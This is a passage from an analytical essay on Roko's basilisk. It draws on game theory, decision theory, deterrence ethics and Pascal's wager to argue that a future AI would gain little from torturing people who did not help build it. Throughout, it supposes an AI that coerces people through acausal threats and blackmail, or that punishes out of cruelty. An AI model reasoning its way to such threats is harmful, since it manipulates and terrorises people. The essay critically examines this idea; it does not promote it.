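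This second point is useful because Yudkowsky didn't think the first was conclusive. He rejects causal decision theory, and he acknowledged that most arguments for cooperating in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma also count against the claim that the AI gains nothing. He thought that even under decision theories that support such cooperation, the target would need strong grounds for believing that the AI wouldn't defect. The rest of this section covers whether punishing could benefit the AI causally, and the next covers possible non-causal benefits, which depend on decision theory.

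### Punishing in only a few worlds

*Roko's Basilisk May Work on Humans*, a LessWrong post that takes the threat seriously, accepts that punishment would use the AI's resources and proposes a way to use fewer. The AI could punish only in universes that have some improbable, randomly distributed property, and spend nothing on punishment in the others. In a single universe, it could do much the same by drawing a random number and punishing only if the number fell in a narrow range.

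Suppose the AI punishes in one world out of a thousand. Its expected use of resources falls from *k* to *k*/1,000, but the target's expected loss also falls to a thousandth. To frighten her as much as before, the AI would have to make the punishment a thousand times longer. If the resources needed rise in proportion to the length, the expected use returns to *k*. The AI would save resources only if people feared a 1 in 1,000 chance of torment nearly as much as certain torment.

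The proposal also fails to answer the objection that punishing is pointless. A thousandth of *k* is still more than zero, and the AI still can't cause the target to have helped, so it would do better to punish in no worlds. The post's answer is that the AI would exist in a larger share of possible worlds if it had this policy, but the AI could not cause that benefit after it had come to exist.

### Reputation

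Courts punish crimes that nobody can undo, partly to discourage other people from committing new ones. Perhaps the AI could likewise punish the target to influence somebody else.

In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten examined this kind of reasoning with an imaginary chain store. *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) describes the example in detail. The store has a branch in each of 20 towns. In each town in turn, a possible competitor decides whether to open a shop, and everyone sees what happened in the earlier towns.

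| What happens in a town | Chain store's profit | Competitor's profit |
|---|---|---|
| The competitor stays away | 5 | 1 |
| The competitor opens and the store responds peacefully | 2 | 2 |
| The competitor opens and the store starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

If everyone is fully rational and knows that everyone else is, the store never fights, even though it seems obvious that it should fight the first few competitors to frighten off the rest. In the twentieth town there is nobody left to frighten, so the store will respond peacefully and the last competitor will open. Fighting in the nineteenth town therefore can't deter anyone either, and the same reasoning works back to the first town. All 20 competitors open, and the store earns 40 in total.

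Selten called this a paradox because deterrence looks like the more sensible strategy. Trockel imagines a store that fights the first seven competitors, earning nothing, and thereby scares off the next nine. By then it has earned 45, already more than it would have made from 20 peaceful responses. After watching seven price wars, the eighth competitor might reasonably trust what she has seen over a proof that the store would never fight.

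Kreps and Wilson found that a little doubt is enough to make deterrence rational. If competitors think there is a small chance that the store enjoys fighting, a store that dislikes fighting has a reason to fight anyway, because one peaceful response would reveal its dislike and lead all the later competitors to enter. In one of their examples, a competitor would gain as much from a peaceful response as she would lose in a price war, and the chance that the store enjoys fighting is 1 in 10. By their formula, the first 17 of 20 competitors would stay away. The chance would have to be above one half to keep out a lone competitor, but with 20 competitors, anything above about one in a million is enough to keep out the first.

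The effect depends on later competitors who can still change their minds. The AI's targets all choose before it exists, as if all 20 shops had to open or stay away before anyone had founded the chain store. Punishing one target can't frighten the next, because the next one has already chosen. The demand can also no longer be met, since nobody can help to create a machine that already exists.

The AI might still want to intimidate people who are alive at the time, or other AIs, into doing something new. Tormenting those who refused long ago would show them that it was ruthless. This is probably the best causal reason for carrying out the threat, but it is not a strong one. If the AI wants people to obey its present orders, punishing someone who disobeys a present order would be a clearer warning. The punishment would also have to be visible, and torment inside a private simulation would intimidate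 nobody. The AI could publish a record of the torment, but it could also fake one without tormenting anyone.

A reputation for cruelty could also put the punishing AI at risk. *Roko's Basilisk May Work on Humans* considers the possibility that an AI friendly to living beings would attack one that tortured them. The punishing AI would have to count that risk as part of *k*. According to the post, the risk is probably not large, partly because such AIs may be too far apart ever to meet. But if the computing takes almost no resources, even a small risk of attack could make up most of *k*.

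### Precommitment

Philosophers writing about nuclear weapons have debated whether to carry out a threat after it has failed to deter. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) describes a nation that could probably prevent a nuclear attack by intending to retaliate. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill many millions of innocent people and might produce enough fallout to destroy the human race. *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* (Kroon, 1996) presents the moral argument that such retaliation serves no useful purpose, because it comes only after deterrence has failed.

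A nation in this position might have good reason to intend to retaliate but no good reason to do it. Kavka argues that forming this intention could even be morally right, but that a rational and morally good agent could not have it, because she would know that she should not carry it out. The nation could avoid this problem by building a machine that retaliates automatically, so that no one has to make the later decision, and making sure its enemies know about it. The threat would then be real, even if everyone in the nation would want to turn the machine off after an attack.

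This works because the nation exists before its enemies decide. The AI doesn't exist when the target decides, so it can't bind itself in time to influence her. If it binds itself afterwards, it only makes itself worse off.

A defender of the threat could reply that the AI might commit itself to punishing before it finds out what she did. Suppose it seals all its records from before its creation, installs a program that will punish anyone who refused, and then opens the records. An AI that follows causal decision theory would still rather not install the program. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that she refused, installing the program has an expected cost of 0.9 × *k* and can't change her choice, which is already in the sealed records.

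Such an AI might still want to become an agent that carries out its threats, because that could help it in later disputes. But causal reasoning favours this change only for threats against people who can still respond to it. The AI would therefore have a reason to commit to punishing people who defy it from then on, but not people who made their choice decades earlier.

In *Assure and Threaten*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1994) questions whether a rational agent needs to bind itself at all. He imagines two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Each would do better if they worked together on both harvests. The farmer whose crops ripen first is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he would gain nothing by returning his neighbour's help. The neighbour foresees this and doesn't help, so both harvest alone. Gauthier argues that the first farmer has misunderstood his reasons.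 The best plan the farmer can sincerely adopt is to promise to return the help and then do so, and Gauthier thinks this plan gives him a reason to keep his word when the time comes.

If that is right, perhaps the AI's best plan includes punishing, and it should stick to that plan. But a farmer who keeps his word is still better off than if he had harvested alone, whereas an AI that punishes after a refusal is worse off by *k* than if it had never had the plan. Gauthier defended carrying out deterrent threats in the 1980s, but his 1994 theory supports keeping assurances and abandoning threats that have failed. In *Devil's Bargains*, the philosopher David Lewis admired Gauthier's earlier work on deterrence but sided with Kavka against him. The AI's case is weaker than the farmer's or the nation's, because the AI could not have adopted any plan before the target chose.

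### Builders who design it to punish

The people who build the AI exist at the same time as the target, so they could make the commitment on the AI's behalf. They could write the punishment into the design, publish the design, and tell everyone that the finished machine will torment those who refused. The machine would then be like one of the chain stores that Trockel discusses, which fights every competitor because it has no other option. The target could no longer work backwards from the last move to conclude that the AI won't punish, because the punishment would be automatic.

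This would be an ordinary threat. Someone would have made it, and the target could learn of it and respond, so explaining it would not require an unusual decision theory. In Roko's scenario, by contrast, the AI reasons its way to punishing people without anyone intending it to.

The builders also have reason to abandon the threat. Shortly before they switch the machine on, they have already received all the help they will get, so removing the punishment would lose them nothing and would save the machine *k*. They might also prefer not to be responsible for torture. The target should therefore expect them to remove the punishment, unless they have made removal impossible or want it for some other reason. Even if they are sincere, she would have to believe that the punishing part will survive every redesign between the first announcement and the finished machine.

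It is also hard to see why the AI's builders would design it to punish people. A public threat of torture would frighten some people into helping the project and others into trying to stop it. Someone who works on the AI out of fear has a particularly good reason to leave the punishment out, because a machine that never punishes anyone can't punish her. According to RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky has said that if he expected some design to punish people in this way, he would build a different AI.

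An AI designed to punish is still possible, and a cult or a dictator might want one. If a group with a realistic chance of building such an AI announced that it would, the target would have evidence that she now lacks, and also a strong reason to help stop the group. Without an announcement, the possibility that unknown builders are secretly planning the punishment gives her little reason to comply, because a secret plan can't be meant to persuade her.

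### An AI that wants to punish

The calculation changes if punishing is one of the AI's goals. If tormenting people who refused is worth *v* to the AI, it gets *v* − *k* by punishing, so it has a reason to follow through when *v* is greater than *k*. The threat would be credible in the sense used here, although the AI would not be punishing to deter anyone. Kreps and Wilson make the same change to the chain store when they suppose that it may enjoy fighting. They also quote the economist F. M. Scherer, who suggested that the fear of irrational aggression may be what keeps competitors out of a market. An AI with a serious defect might similarly punish people for no good reason.

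Backward reasoning can't exclude such an AI, so the target has to estimate how likely it is. In the earlier example, the other three factors multiply to 1 in 10,000, and she would lose 1,000 days by complying or 1 trillion days if punished. She should comply if the chance that the AI follows through is above 1 in 100,000 and helping would remove the danger. Given what we know about AI, it would be hard to show that the chance is lower than that.

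The condition that complying removes the danger matters more. An AI that likes causing pain has no obvious reason to spare the people who helped it. If it would torment everyone it could reach, people would gain nothing by complying. The wager works only if the AI wants to hurt those who refused and spare those who helped. In Roko's scenario, the AI had a strategic reason to treat the two groups differently, because sparing helpers was part of the incentive to help. Without that reason, this combination is just one of many things an AI could happen to want.

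Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an AI able to punish would torment people for its own reasons, and that 1 in 1,000 such AIs would spare those who had helped. The chance that an AI able to punish would torment people but spare its helpers is then 1 in 10 million, one hundredth of the chance that would justify complying. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, and a longer punishment could reverse the result again. But the example shows why a general fear of cruel AI is not a reason to help build one. Helping might also make a cruel AI more likely to exist.

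A reader's comment under *Roko's Basilisk May Work on Humans* distinguishes acausal threats from possible futures in which an AI torments people because it is powerful and hostile. The commenter thinks most people who consider the question expect a dangerous AI to kill people through indifference, and that it would take further bad luck for the AI to want to hurt them.

### Why God's punishment is different

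Pascal never had to show that God would gain anything by rewarding or punishing people. Believers who expect God to punish people usually rely on scripture, the teaching of a church, or the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, rather than on what would serve God's interests. A critic may doubt all of these grounds, but she can't refute them by pointing out that the punishment comes too late to change what anyone did.

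Punishment justified by desert responds to a past wrong. A judge who believes in desert might sentence a dying man for murder even if nobody else would ever hear of the sentence. For her, the past murder is the reason to punish, whereas for someone who punishes only to deter, it is too late to prevent that murder. If we put a just God into the table at the start of this section, we have to add the value of doing justice to the last row. An omnipotent God has a *k* of zero, so power alone leaves the choice open, and any value in doing justice would decide it in favor of punishing.

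God also exists before anyone chooses, so he could announce a punishment and commit to it in advance, and many believers think he has. The AI cannot do either before the target decides, because it does not exist yet.

An AI could in principle care about justice too, and it would then punish only people who deserved it. Someone who declined to give money to a speculative project has not obviously done anything wrong. Roko conceded that the punishment he described would be unjust, and he expected it only because he thought it would work as an incentive. If it would not work, the target has no teaching or tradition that would still lead her to expect punishment.

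## What the decision theories say about giving in

An AI that follows causal decision theory has no reason to punish the target once she has refused, because by then nothing it does can get her to help. Roko instead imagined an AI that would choose a policy for dealing with refusers, taking into account that people might have predicted the policy before the AI existed. Whether such a policy puts any pressure on the target depends on how well she can predict the AI and how she responds to her prediction.

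### How a later agent could influence an earlier one

LessWrong's example of Alice and Bob is the most favorable case for Roko's argument. Alice is certain that Bob will exist, and she has an exact copy of his program. If she leaves him no money, the program outputs either "punish" or "do nothing", and she can find out which by running her copy before she decides.

When Bob runs the program years later, he must get the same answer Alice got. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares this kind of link to the one between two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if both work, both give 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048. Bob therefore asks which output would be better for him, given that Alice's copy produces the same one. He doesn't need to think that he is changing the past. If Alice pays whenever she sees "punish", he gets more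 money with a program that outputs "punish".

The argument depends on that last condition. Alice also has a policy, and it might be to leave no money, whatever Bob's program does. In that case "punish" brings Bob no money and gives him the trouble of punishing her, so he does better with "do nothing". Each of them would like the other to treat their policy as fixed and adapt to it, and Roko assumed that Alice would be the one to adapt.

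An agent may be able to follow through on acausal threats even if it would not give in to such threats itself. According to LessWrong's article, nobody has formally shown that functional decision theory's close relatives give in to blackmail, or proved that they are immune to it.

Bob also does things Alice likes if she pays him, and that half of his program could be part of a fair exchange. In his angry 2010 comment, Yudkowsky thought it obvious that agents of this kind should accept acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignore acausal blackmail. Roko's AI has nothing to trade, because all it does for people who comply is leave them alone.

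### When a policy of punishing pays

An AI that chooses between policies has to compare the help a policy brings in with the punishments it requires. Let *x* be the share of targets who comply if the AI's policy is to punish refusers, and *y* the share who comply if its policy is to leave everyone alone. As before, *g* is what the AI gains from one person's help and *k* is what it loses by punishing one person. The policy of punishing is better for the AI only if:

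(*x* − *y*) × *g* > (1 − *x*) × *k*

Suppose a million people know that the AI might exist. A thousand of them would help it without any threat, and the policy of punishing refusers brings in another thousand. The AI then has 998,000 refusers to punish, so the policy benefits it only if each extra helper is worth more than the burden of carrying out 998 punishments.

An AI that doesn't care about people and has a planet-sized computer could easily meet this condition, but Roko's benevolent AI could not. In the earlier example, each punishment cancelled 1 trillion days of good life, and each day earlier that the AI arrived added 1.5 billion. To make up for 998,000 punishments, the extra thousand helpers would have to make the AI arrive about 1.8 million years earlier.

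The extra helpers also have to be people who comply because of the AI's actual policy. If a forum post frightened them, and they would have helped whatever the AI was really going to do, they count towards *y* as well as *x*. The left-hand side is then zero, and punishing is a net loss for the AI however small *k* is.

### Mechanical blackmail

Functional decision theorists have worked out their response to threats in a simpler case, which Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would ruin her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it. She doesn't want to be ruined, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. The victim then receives a letter explaining the situation.

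A victim who follows causal or evidential decision theory compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pays. The blackmailer can foresee this, so such people are safe to blackmail. A functional decision theorist compares two policies. If her policy is to pay, the blackmailer predicts this and starts the program. If her policy is to refuse, the blackmailer leaves her alone unless the prediction is wrong.

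| Victim's policy | Chance that the blackmailer starts the program | Loss if she does | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 100% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Refuse, with a 0.09% chance of a mistake | 0.09% | $1,000,000 | $900 |
| Refuse, with a 0.11% chance of a mistake | 0.11% | $1,000,000 | $1,100 |

Refusing is the better policy as long as the blackmailer wrongly threatens refusers less than 0.1% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a rate of 0.09% and conclude that the victim should refuse even after receiving the letter, although she then knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will ruin her. They add that she should pay if the rate is 0.011%, which must be a slip for 0.11%, since her expected loss from refusing at 0.011% would be only $110.

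The 0.1% is the demand divided by the harm, the same ratio that gave the target's break-even probability. This ratio varies widely between threats. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a similar case in which a researcher demands $100 million from a stock-trading AI and threatens to release a virus that would lose it $150 million. Refusing is the better policy in that case unless the researcher wrongly threatens refusers more than two thirds of the time. In the AI threat example, the target would lose 1,000 days by complying and 1 trillion days if punished, so refusing is better only if refusers face less than a 1 in a billion chance of punishment.

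Functional decision theory therefore still requires the target to estimate a probability, but the relevant one is now the chance of punishment in a world where people who reason as she does refuse. That chance should be lower, because a threat isn't worth carrying out against people it doesn't persuade to help. But if the punishment is extremely long, the chance has to be extremely low for refusing to be the better choice.

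The blackmailer in the example also makes a separate prediction about each victim. An AI that could predict people equally well would threaten only those who were going to give in, so it would have nobody to punish. A less discriminating AI might have one policy for everybody. It could then punish a person who refused, because the policy had worked on others, and her refusal would protect her only if enough other people also refused.

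### Why an evidential decision theorist pays

Evidential decision theorists can also lose money to a threat that has no effect on the danger it mentions. In Soares and Fallenstein's evidential blackmail problem, a stock-trading AI estimates a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in, which would cost it $150 million. A researcher known for her honesty finds out whether there is a scandal and perfectly predicts whether the AI would pay her $100 million if she asked. She sends her request only if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI won't pay. Her message explains all this but doesn't reveal which is the case.

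Suppose the AI follows evidential decision theory and receives the message. It would conclude from learning that it had paid that there was no scandal and it had lost only $100 million, and from learning that it had refused that there was a scandal and it had lost $150 million. So it pays, although paying can't change whether the scandal has already happened.

We can compare the two policies from before the message arrives. An AI that refuses loses $150 million in the 0.4% of cases with a scandal, or $0.6 million on average. An AI that pays has the same losses from scandals and pays the researcher $100 million in the other 99.6% of cases, for an average loss of $100.2 million.

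An evidential decision theorist can defend herself in the smoking case by saying that she already feels her inclination, but that defence doesn't help here. Yudkowsky and Soares tell the same story about a house that may have termites, and they point out that an evidential decision theorist pays even if she knows her own mind perfectly.

| | Mechanical blackmail | Evidential blackmail |
|---|---|---|
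| Causal decision theorist | Pays | Refuses |
| Evidential decision theorist | Pays | Pays |
| Functional decision theorist | Refuses, if mistakes are rare enough | Refuses |

None of these rows applies directly to the AI threat. A causal decision theorist pays the mechanical blackmailer because the program is already running. The target of the AI threat also chooses before any punishment, so her help could cause the AI to spare her. If she were a causal decision theorist and certain that it would otherwise punish her, she would comply. This argument fails if the AI is also a causal decision theorist, since it would then have no reason to follow through. If the AI might decide by policy instead, she has to estimate the chance that it will.

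An evidential decision theorist has no honest message about which outcome goes with which choice. Refusing would be bad news if people who refuse are more likely to suffer. But it would also be evidence that other people who think like her refuse, and so that the AI would gain little from a policy of punishment. Complying would be evidence that such threats work and that the AI has more helpers, both of which make a punishing AI more likely. Knowing Roko's argument isn't enough for her to tell which of these considerations is stronger.

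### How much the target would have to know

Unlike Alice, who has Bob's program, the target has only some ideas about what a future AI might do. In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote that "literally nobody on Earth" had the knowledge needed to make themselves open to this kind of blackmail, even if they tried. He explained that under his own decision theory, two players in a prisoner's dilemma need to know certain things about each other before they can cooperate, even when both want to. The target has no reason to try to make herself open to blackmail, because succeeding would only give an AI a motive to hurt her.

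It matters whether the target can know that the AI would really punish her, because the AI could bluff. If she can't tell an AI that would punish her from one that only wants her to think so, she gives both the same help, and the bluffer never has to punish anyone.

Suppose she can tell them apart to some degree. She predicts the AI's policy correctly with probability *a*, and complies whenever she predicts punishment. She then complies with probability *a* if the AI really would punish her and 1 − *a* if it would not, so punishing pays only if:

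(2*a* − 1) × *g* > (1 − *a*) × *k*

| Chance that her prediction is correct (*a*) | How much her help must be worth to the AI |
|---|---|
| 50% | No amount is enough |
| 51% | More than 24.5 punishments |
| 90% | More than an eighth of a punishment |

At 50% she is only guessing. The second row is less comforting, because an AI that could punish her while losing almost nothing would need her to do only slightly better than a guess. Yudkowsky's reply therefore works only if her beliefs about the AI's policy don't depend on what that policy really is, which is a stronger condition than her knowing little about the AI.

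For a present-day reader, that is very plausible. She gets her ideas about punishing AIs from films, forum posts and her own imagination, all of which would be the same whether or not some future AI was going to punish anyone. If there were a faint connection, it could also make people less willing to help, for example if they saw early signs that a design was cruel. Even if she could predict a benevolent AI well, her help would have to be worth a great deal to justify punishing her, because such an AI counts her suffering as a loss.

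Defenders of the threat reply that she doesn't need to understand the whole AI. They say she only has to share one short piece of reasoning with it, that punishing people who don't help is worthwhile because people who expect punishment will help. The comparison with calculators supports them up to a point, because you can predict what an unfamiliar calculator will show for 6,288 + 1,048 by doing the sum yourself, without knowing how it was built.

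A sum has one correct answer that depends only on the numbers, but whether punishing is worthwhile for an AI depends on its goals, what it would have to give up to punish, and how many people would give in. The AI would know these things, but the target doesn't. It could also go through the short argument, see that the target can't check what it does next, and decide not to punish her. If she is clever enough to include that step in her prediction, she no longer predicts punishment.

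The short argument also leaves out her side of the problem. If it is simple enough for her and the AI to share, they can also share the thought that people who see through the threat will refuse, which makes the threat useless. Anyone who says the AI must accept the first thought and ignore the second has to explain why.

In his 2010 comment, Yudkowsky told readers not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive. The warning has alarmed some people, but in the same comment he doubted that anyone foolish enough to try would know the necessary details, and said he wasn't sure he knew them himself. Someone who understands Roko's argument, or has worried about it for years, still doesn't have a copy of the program, as Alice does.

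### Threateners that punish anyway

Refusing protects the functional decision theorist because the blackmailer takes her policy into account. If a blackmailer started the program for everybody, whether or not they would pay, a refuser would always lose $1,000,000 and a payer would always lose $1,000. The functional decision theorist would then pay, because a policy of refusing would not prevent the program from starting.

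So functional decision theory doesn't rule out giving in. The target still has to allow for AIs that would punish refusers regardless, and the earlier threshold, a 1 in 100,000 chance of follow-through, still applies to them. An AI might behave this way because it wants to hurt refusers for its own reasons, or because it has committed itself to punishing them so that people would stop relying on refusal to deter it.

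The second possibility leads to what decision theorists call a commitment race. Each side wants to commit before the other settles on a policy, the AI to punishing, so that the target has to adapt, and the target to refusing, so that the AI drops the threat. If both rush to commit, she refuses and it punishes her, which is the worst result for both.

LessWrong's article quotes Yudkowsky as saying that such races arise only between agents who "act like idiots" when they meet someone who seems committed. His example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. Suppose Yudkowsky is proposing how to divide $10 and thinks $5 each is fair, but the other player announces that he will reject anything less than $6. Yudkowsky would offer him the $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then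 expects slightly less than the $5 he would have got by asking for the fair amount, and he can't improve on this by committing earlier.

If Yudkowsky offers the $6 five times in six, he keeps $4 each of those times and averages about $3.33, less than the $5 a fair division would have given him. He accepts this loss so that nobody gains by making greedy demands of him.

The same idea applies to the AI. If the target complies with probability *p*, her help is worth *g* to the AI, and punishing her loses it *k*, then a policy of punishing refusal is worth *p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *k* to the AI. This is no better than leaving her alone as long as *p* is at most *k*/(*g* + *k*). If *k* is a millionth of *g*, she can comply with a probability of at most about one in a million without making the policy worthwhile, so for practical purposes she should refuse.

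Yudkowsky said he expected the correct version of this reasoning to cover all such cases, but he did not prove it. LessWrong's article likewise recommends credibly committing to refuse blackmailers, while noting that nobody has solved the general problem. Both pieces of advice work against an AI that adapts to the target's policy, but not against one that has stopped adapting.

The order of events does help her here, because no AI has yet committed itself to punishing her, and an AI that wants to gain from its threats would gain nothing by committing after she has chosen. A defender of the threat could say that the order in time is irrelevant, because she and the AI only have to think about each other's reasoning. But in that case there is no more reason to put the AI's reasoning first than hers.

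### Criticisms of functional decision theory

Many academic philosophers don't accept functional decision theory. One version of it passed peer review in *The Journal of Philosophy*, where *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presents it as a solution to counterexamples to both causal and evidential decision theory. Another philosophy journal rejected Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on the theory. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed that paper, published his criticisms on his blog.

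In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines that you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and that you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is very good at predicting people but can make mistakes, and you know you will never be in such a situation again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. A functional decision theorist refuses, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you have already been blackmailed, and "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

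The philosopher William MacAskill gives a more extreme example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You are choosing between two open boxes. You can see a bomb in the left box, and if you take that box you will burn to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that you would take the right one. If she had predicted that you would take the left box, she would have left it empty. She makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases.

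The functional decision theorist takes the left box, which contains the bomb, and burns to death. As a policy, taking the left box saves $100 in almost every case and kills you once in 10²⁴ cases, so it looks better unless avoiding death is worth more than $10²⁶ to you. MacAskill objects that you can see the bomb, so you know the left box will kill you. He proposes that if you know for certain what each option will bring, you should choose the one with the better result, and he thinks any acceptable theory must be consistent with this principle.

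A reply posted under MacAskill's essay defends the choice using updateless decision theory, a related theory proposed by the cryptographer Wei Dai. On this view, you should judge a policy by how well it does across all the situations the predictor might have produced, using the probabilities that held before you looked in the box. The bomb case is an extremely rare one of those situations. The two sides disagree about whether that is a good reason to burn to death.

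The target doesn't have to take a side. The victim in Schwarz's example has been blackmailed, and the one in MacAskill's example can see the bomb, so both know what will happen if they stick to their policy. The target has received no letter and seen no punishing AI. She could pay Schwarz's blackmailer his $1, take MacAskill's right-hand box, and still refuse to help the AI because she thinks it unlikely to exist and carry out the threat. The blackmailer's letter shows that somebody has made a prediction about its recipient and started the program, whereas hearing Roko's argument from another person doesn't show that anyone has done either.

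Three other criticisms of functional decision theory also weaken Roko's argument. One is that, to judge an option she will not take, a functional decision theorist has to suppose that her decision procedure gives an output it doesn't give. Schwarz compares this to supposing that a false mathematical statement is true. Anything follows from a falsehood in ordinary mathematics, so we need another account of what would and wouldn't change. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as an open problem. It causes little trouble when Alice has an exact copy of Bob's program, because it is clear enough that her copy would give the new output too. It is much less clear what would change in the mind of someone who has a vague fear of a future AI.

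MacAskill argues that there may be no fact about whether two physical processes are running the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign on every answer we would expect to be positive, and none on every answer we would expect to be negative. It may compute the negative of each sum, or, if a minus sign means "positive" in that country, it may do the same calculations as ours in a different notation. If we can't settle this for calculators, it will be hard to establish that a person's thoughts about an AI run the same procedure as the AI.

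He also points out that a predictor can do well without running anyone's decision procedure. If Scottish people tended to take one box in Newcomb's problem and English people both, a predictor could beat chance by asking players where they came from. On the most natural reading, a functional decision theorist would treat that as a statistical link and take both boxes. The target's beliefs about the AI are probably more like the predictor's beliefs about Scots than like Alice's copy of Bob. If so, functional decision theory gives the AI no reason to think that punishing her would make her past self more likely to have helped.

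Both critics think we can keep what is attractive about refusing threats without the new theory. MacAskill would judge acts and character separately. Paying a blackmailer might be the right act even if it is right to be the sort of person who refuses, because other people can often tell what sort of person you are. Schwarz suggests changing what people care about. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse on ordinary causal grounds, and blackmailers who know this will leave her alone. A target who would hate to help build a torturer can refuse for the same reason. Her reluctance makes *c* larger, though a large enough *H* would still outweigh it.

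### Tests of language models

If the AI's decision theory matters, how present systems reason about such problems may be relevant. In *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024), Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues tested language models from several companies. Some questions had an answer that all decision theorists would accept, while others were on points they dispute. The models' answers to the disputed questions varied considerably. Models that did better on the uncontroversial questions tended to give answers closer to evidential decision theory.

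Developers have since replaced the models in that study. Even for newer ones, an answer about imaginary boxes would be weak evidence of how a system would act when it had something to gain, and weaker evidence about a far more capable AI that nobody has designed. The questions also mostly concern the player's side of the problem. A model that takes one box is cooperating with a predictor who can predict its choice accurately. To punish the target, an AI would need to conclude that she could predict its behavior accurately, that she would give in, and that her help was worth the punishments its policy required, and taking one box doesn't show that a model would conclude any of these.

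## Whether threats from other possible AIs cancel this one

Even if one possible AI concluded that punishing the target was worthwhile, another might punish her for helping the first. If she thinks the two are about equally likely, complying makes her no safer. Philosophers call this reasoning the many-gods objection when it is applied to Pascal's wager.

### Rival gods

Pascal's table has one column for God and one for no God. In 1746 the philosopher Denis Diderot remarked that "An Imam could reason just as well this way". If we replace Pascal's God with one who saves only Muslims, the same arithmetic gives Islam an infinite expected utility. J. L. Mackie added the gods of the Anabaptists, the Mormons and the worshippers of Kali and Odin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Cargile showed that there are infinitely many possible gods by imagining, for every real number,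 a god who prefers contemplating that number to doing anything else.

Diderot's remark doesn't help an unbeliever, who has no chance of salvation from either god. The philosopher Jeff Jordan defends a similar "ecumenical" reply, that we should choose some religion even if the wager can't tell us which. To defend unbelief, we need a god who prefers unbelievers. Michael Martin imagined a "perverse master" who punishes people who wager for him and rewards people who don't. Paul Saka's *Pascal's Wager about God*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a similar "Professor's God", who rewards people for staying humbly sceptical when they lack evidence and punishes those who believe out of self-interest. Saka adds that salvation need not come from a god. In one kind of atheistic Buddhism, people reach nirvana only by clearing their minds of thoughts and desires, and believing in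 God would hinder them.

Duncan's *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* puts three such gods in one table. Each saves one group and lets everyone else cease to exist.

| | A god saves only Christians | A god saves only Muslims | A god saves only sceptics | No god |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose Christianity | Salvation | Finite | Finite | Finite |
| Choose Islam | Finite | Salvation | Finite | Finite |
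| Choose neither | Finite | Finite | Salvation | Finite |

Each of the three choices has one chance of salvation. If salvation has infinite value, all three have the same infinite expected utility, however unlikely the god who saves sceptics may be.

### Ways of breaking the tie

Duncan thinks this version of the objection is too easy. Like Jackson and Rogers in their example of the two heavens, he argues that a likelier infinite prize is better than a less likely one. So choosing neither religion is as good as choosing Christianity only if the god who saves sceptics is about as likely as the god who saves Christians.

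Schlesinger's rule for the coin toss, that we should pursue the most probable infinite prize, has the same effect here. Roy Sorensen objects that the rule is ad hoc, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*. Duncan needs no special rule because he gives salvation an enormous finite value instead of an infinite one.

Pascal's defenders then need a reason to think that his God is the most probable one. Jordan would dismiss outlandish gods because they have "no backing of tradition". Saka finds this hard to distinguish from prejudice, and thinks it is irrational to exclude something you admit is possible when so much is at stake. James Franklin argues that Pascal was addressing worldly Parisians of 1660, who took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. Saka replies that educated Parisians also knew about Islam, Judaism, several kinds of Protestantism and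 the pagan religions of Greece and Rome.

William Lycan and Schlesinger appeal to simplicity. When several scientific theories fit the data equally well, we prefer the simplest. They argue that the idea of an absolutely perfect being is simple in the same way, because all of God's traditional attributes follow from it. A god with a favourite number needs an extra detail that nothing explains.

Bartha later treated the wager as a series of decisions instead of one. Anyone who follows Pascal's advice to act like a believer should find her probabilities changing, and she can then consider the wager again. In each round, the gods that looked like better bets become more probable to her. In a simplified version, suppose she gives 60% to one jealous god and 40% to another, and multiplies each probability by that god's value as a bet, which here equals the probability itself. Rescaled to add up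 to 100%, the results are about 69% and 31%. After a second round they are about 84% and 16%, and she eventually becomes almost certain of the first god. Bartha accepts a set of probabilities only if this process would leave it unchanged. Some sets that favour Pascal's God pass this test, although the approach also raises new difficulties.

Duncan agrees that we should compare the gods' probabilities but doubts that anyone can do it precisely enough. Christians can cite scriptures, which nobody has for a god who saves sceptics. But Duncan thinks a good god would be unlikely to exclude anyone from salvation over an honest belief, so both gods are very improbable. He also argues that if a god had left people without enough evidence, it would be less unfair to reward those who respected the lack of evidence than those who ignored it. This favours the god who saves sceptics, while scripture favours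 the Christian god, and any difference left between their probabilities is a tiny fraction of a percentage point. Duncan concludes that we can't tell which god is likelier, so the wager doesn't single out belief or unbelief.

### Rival AIs

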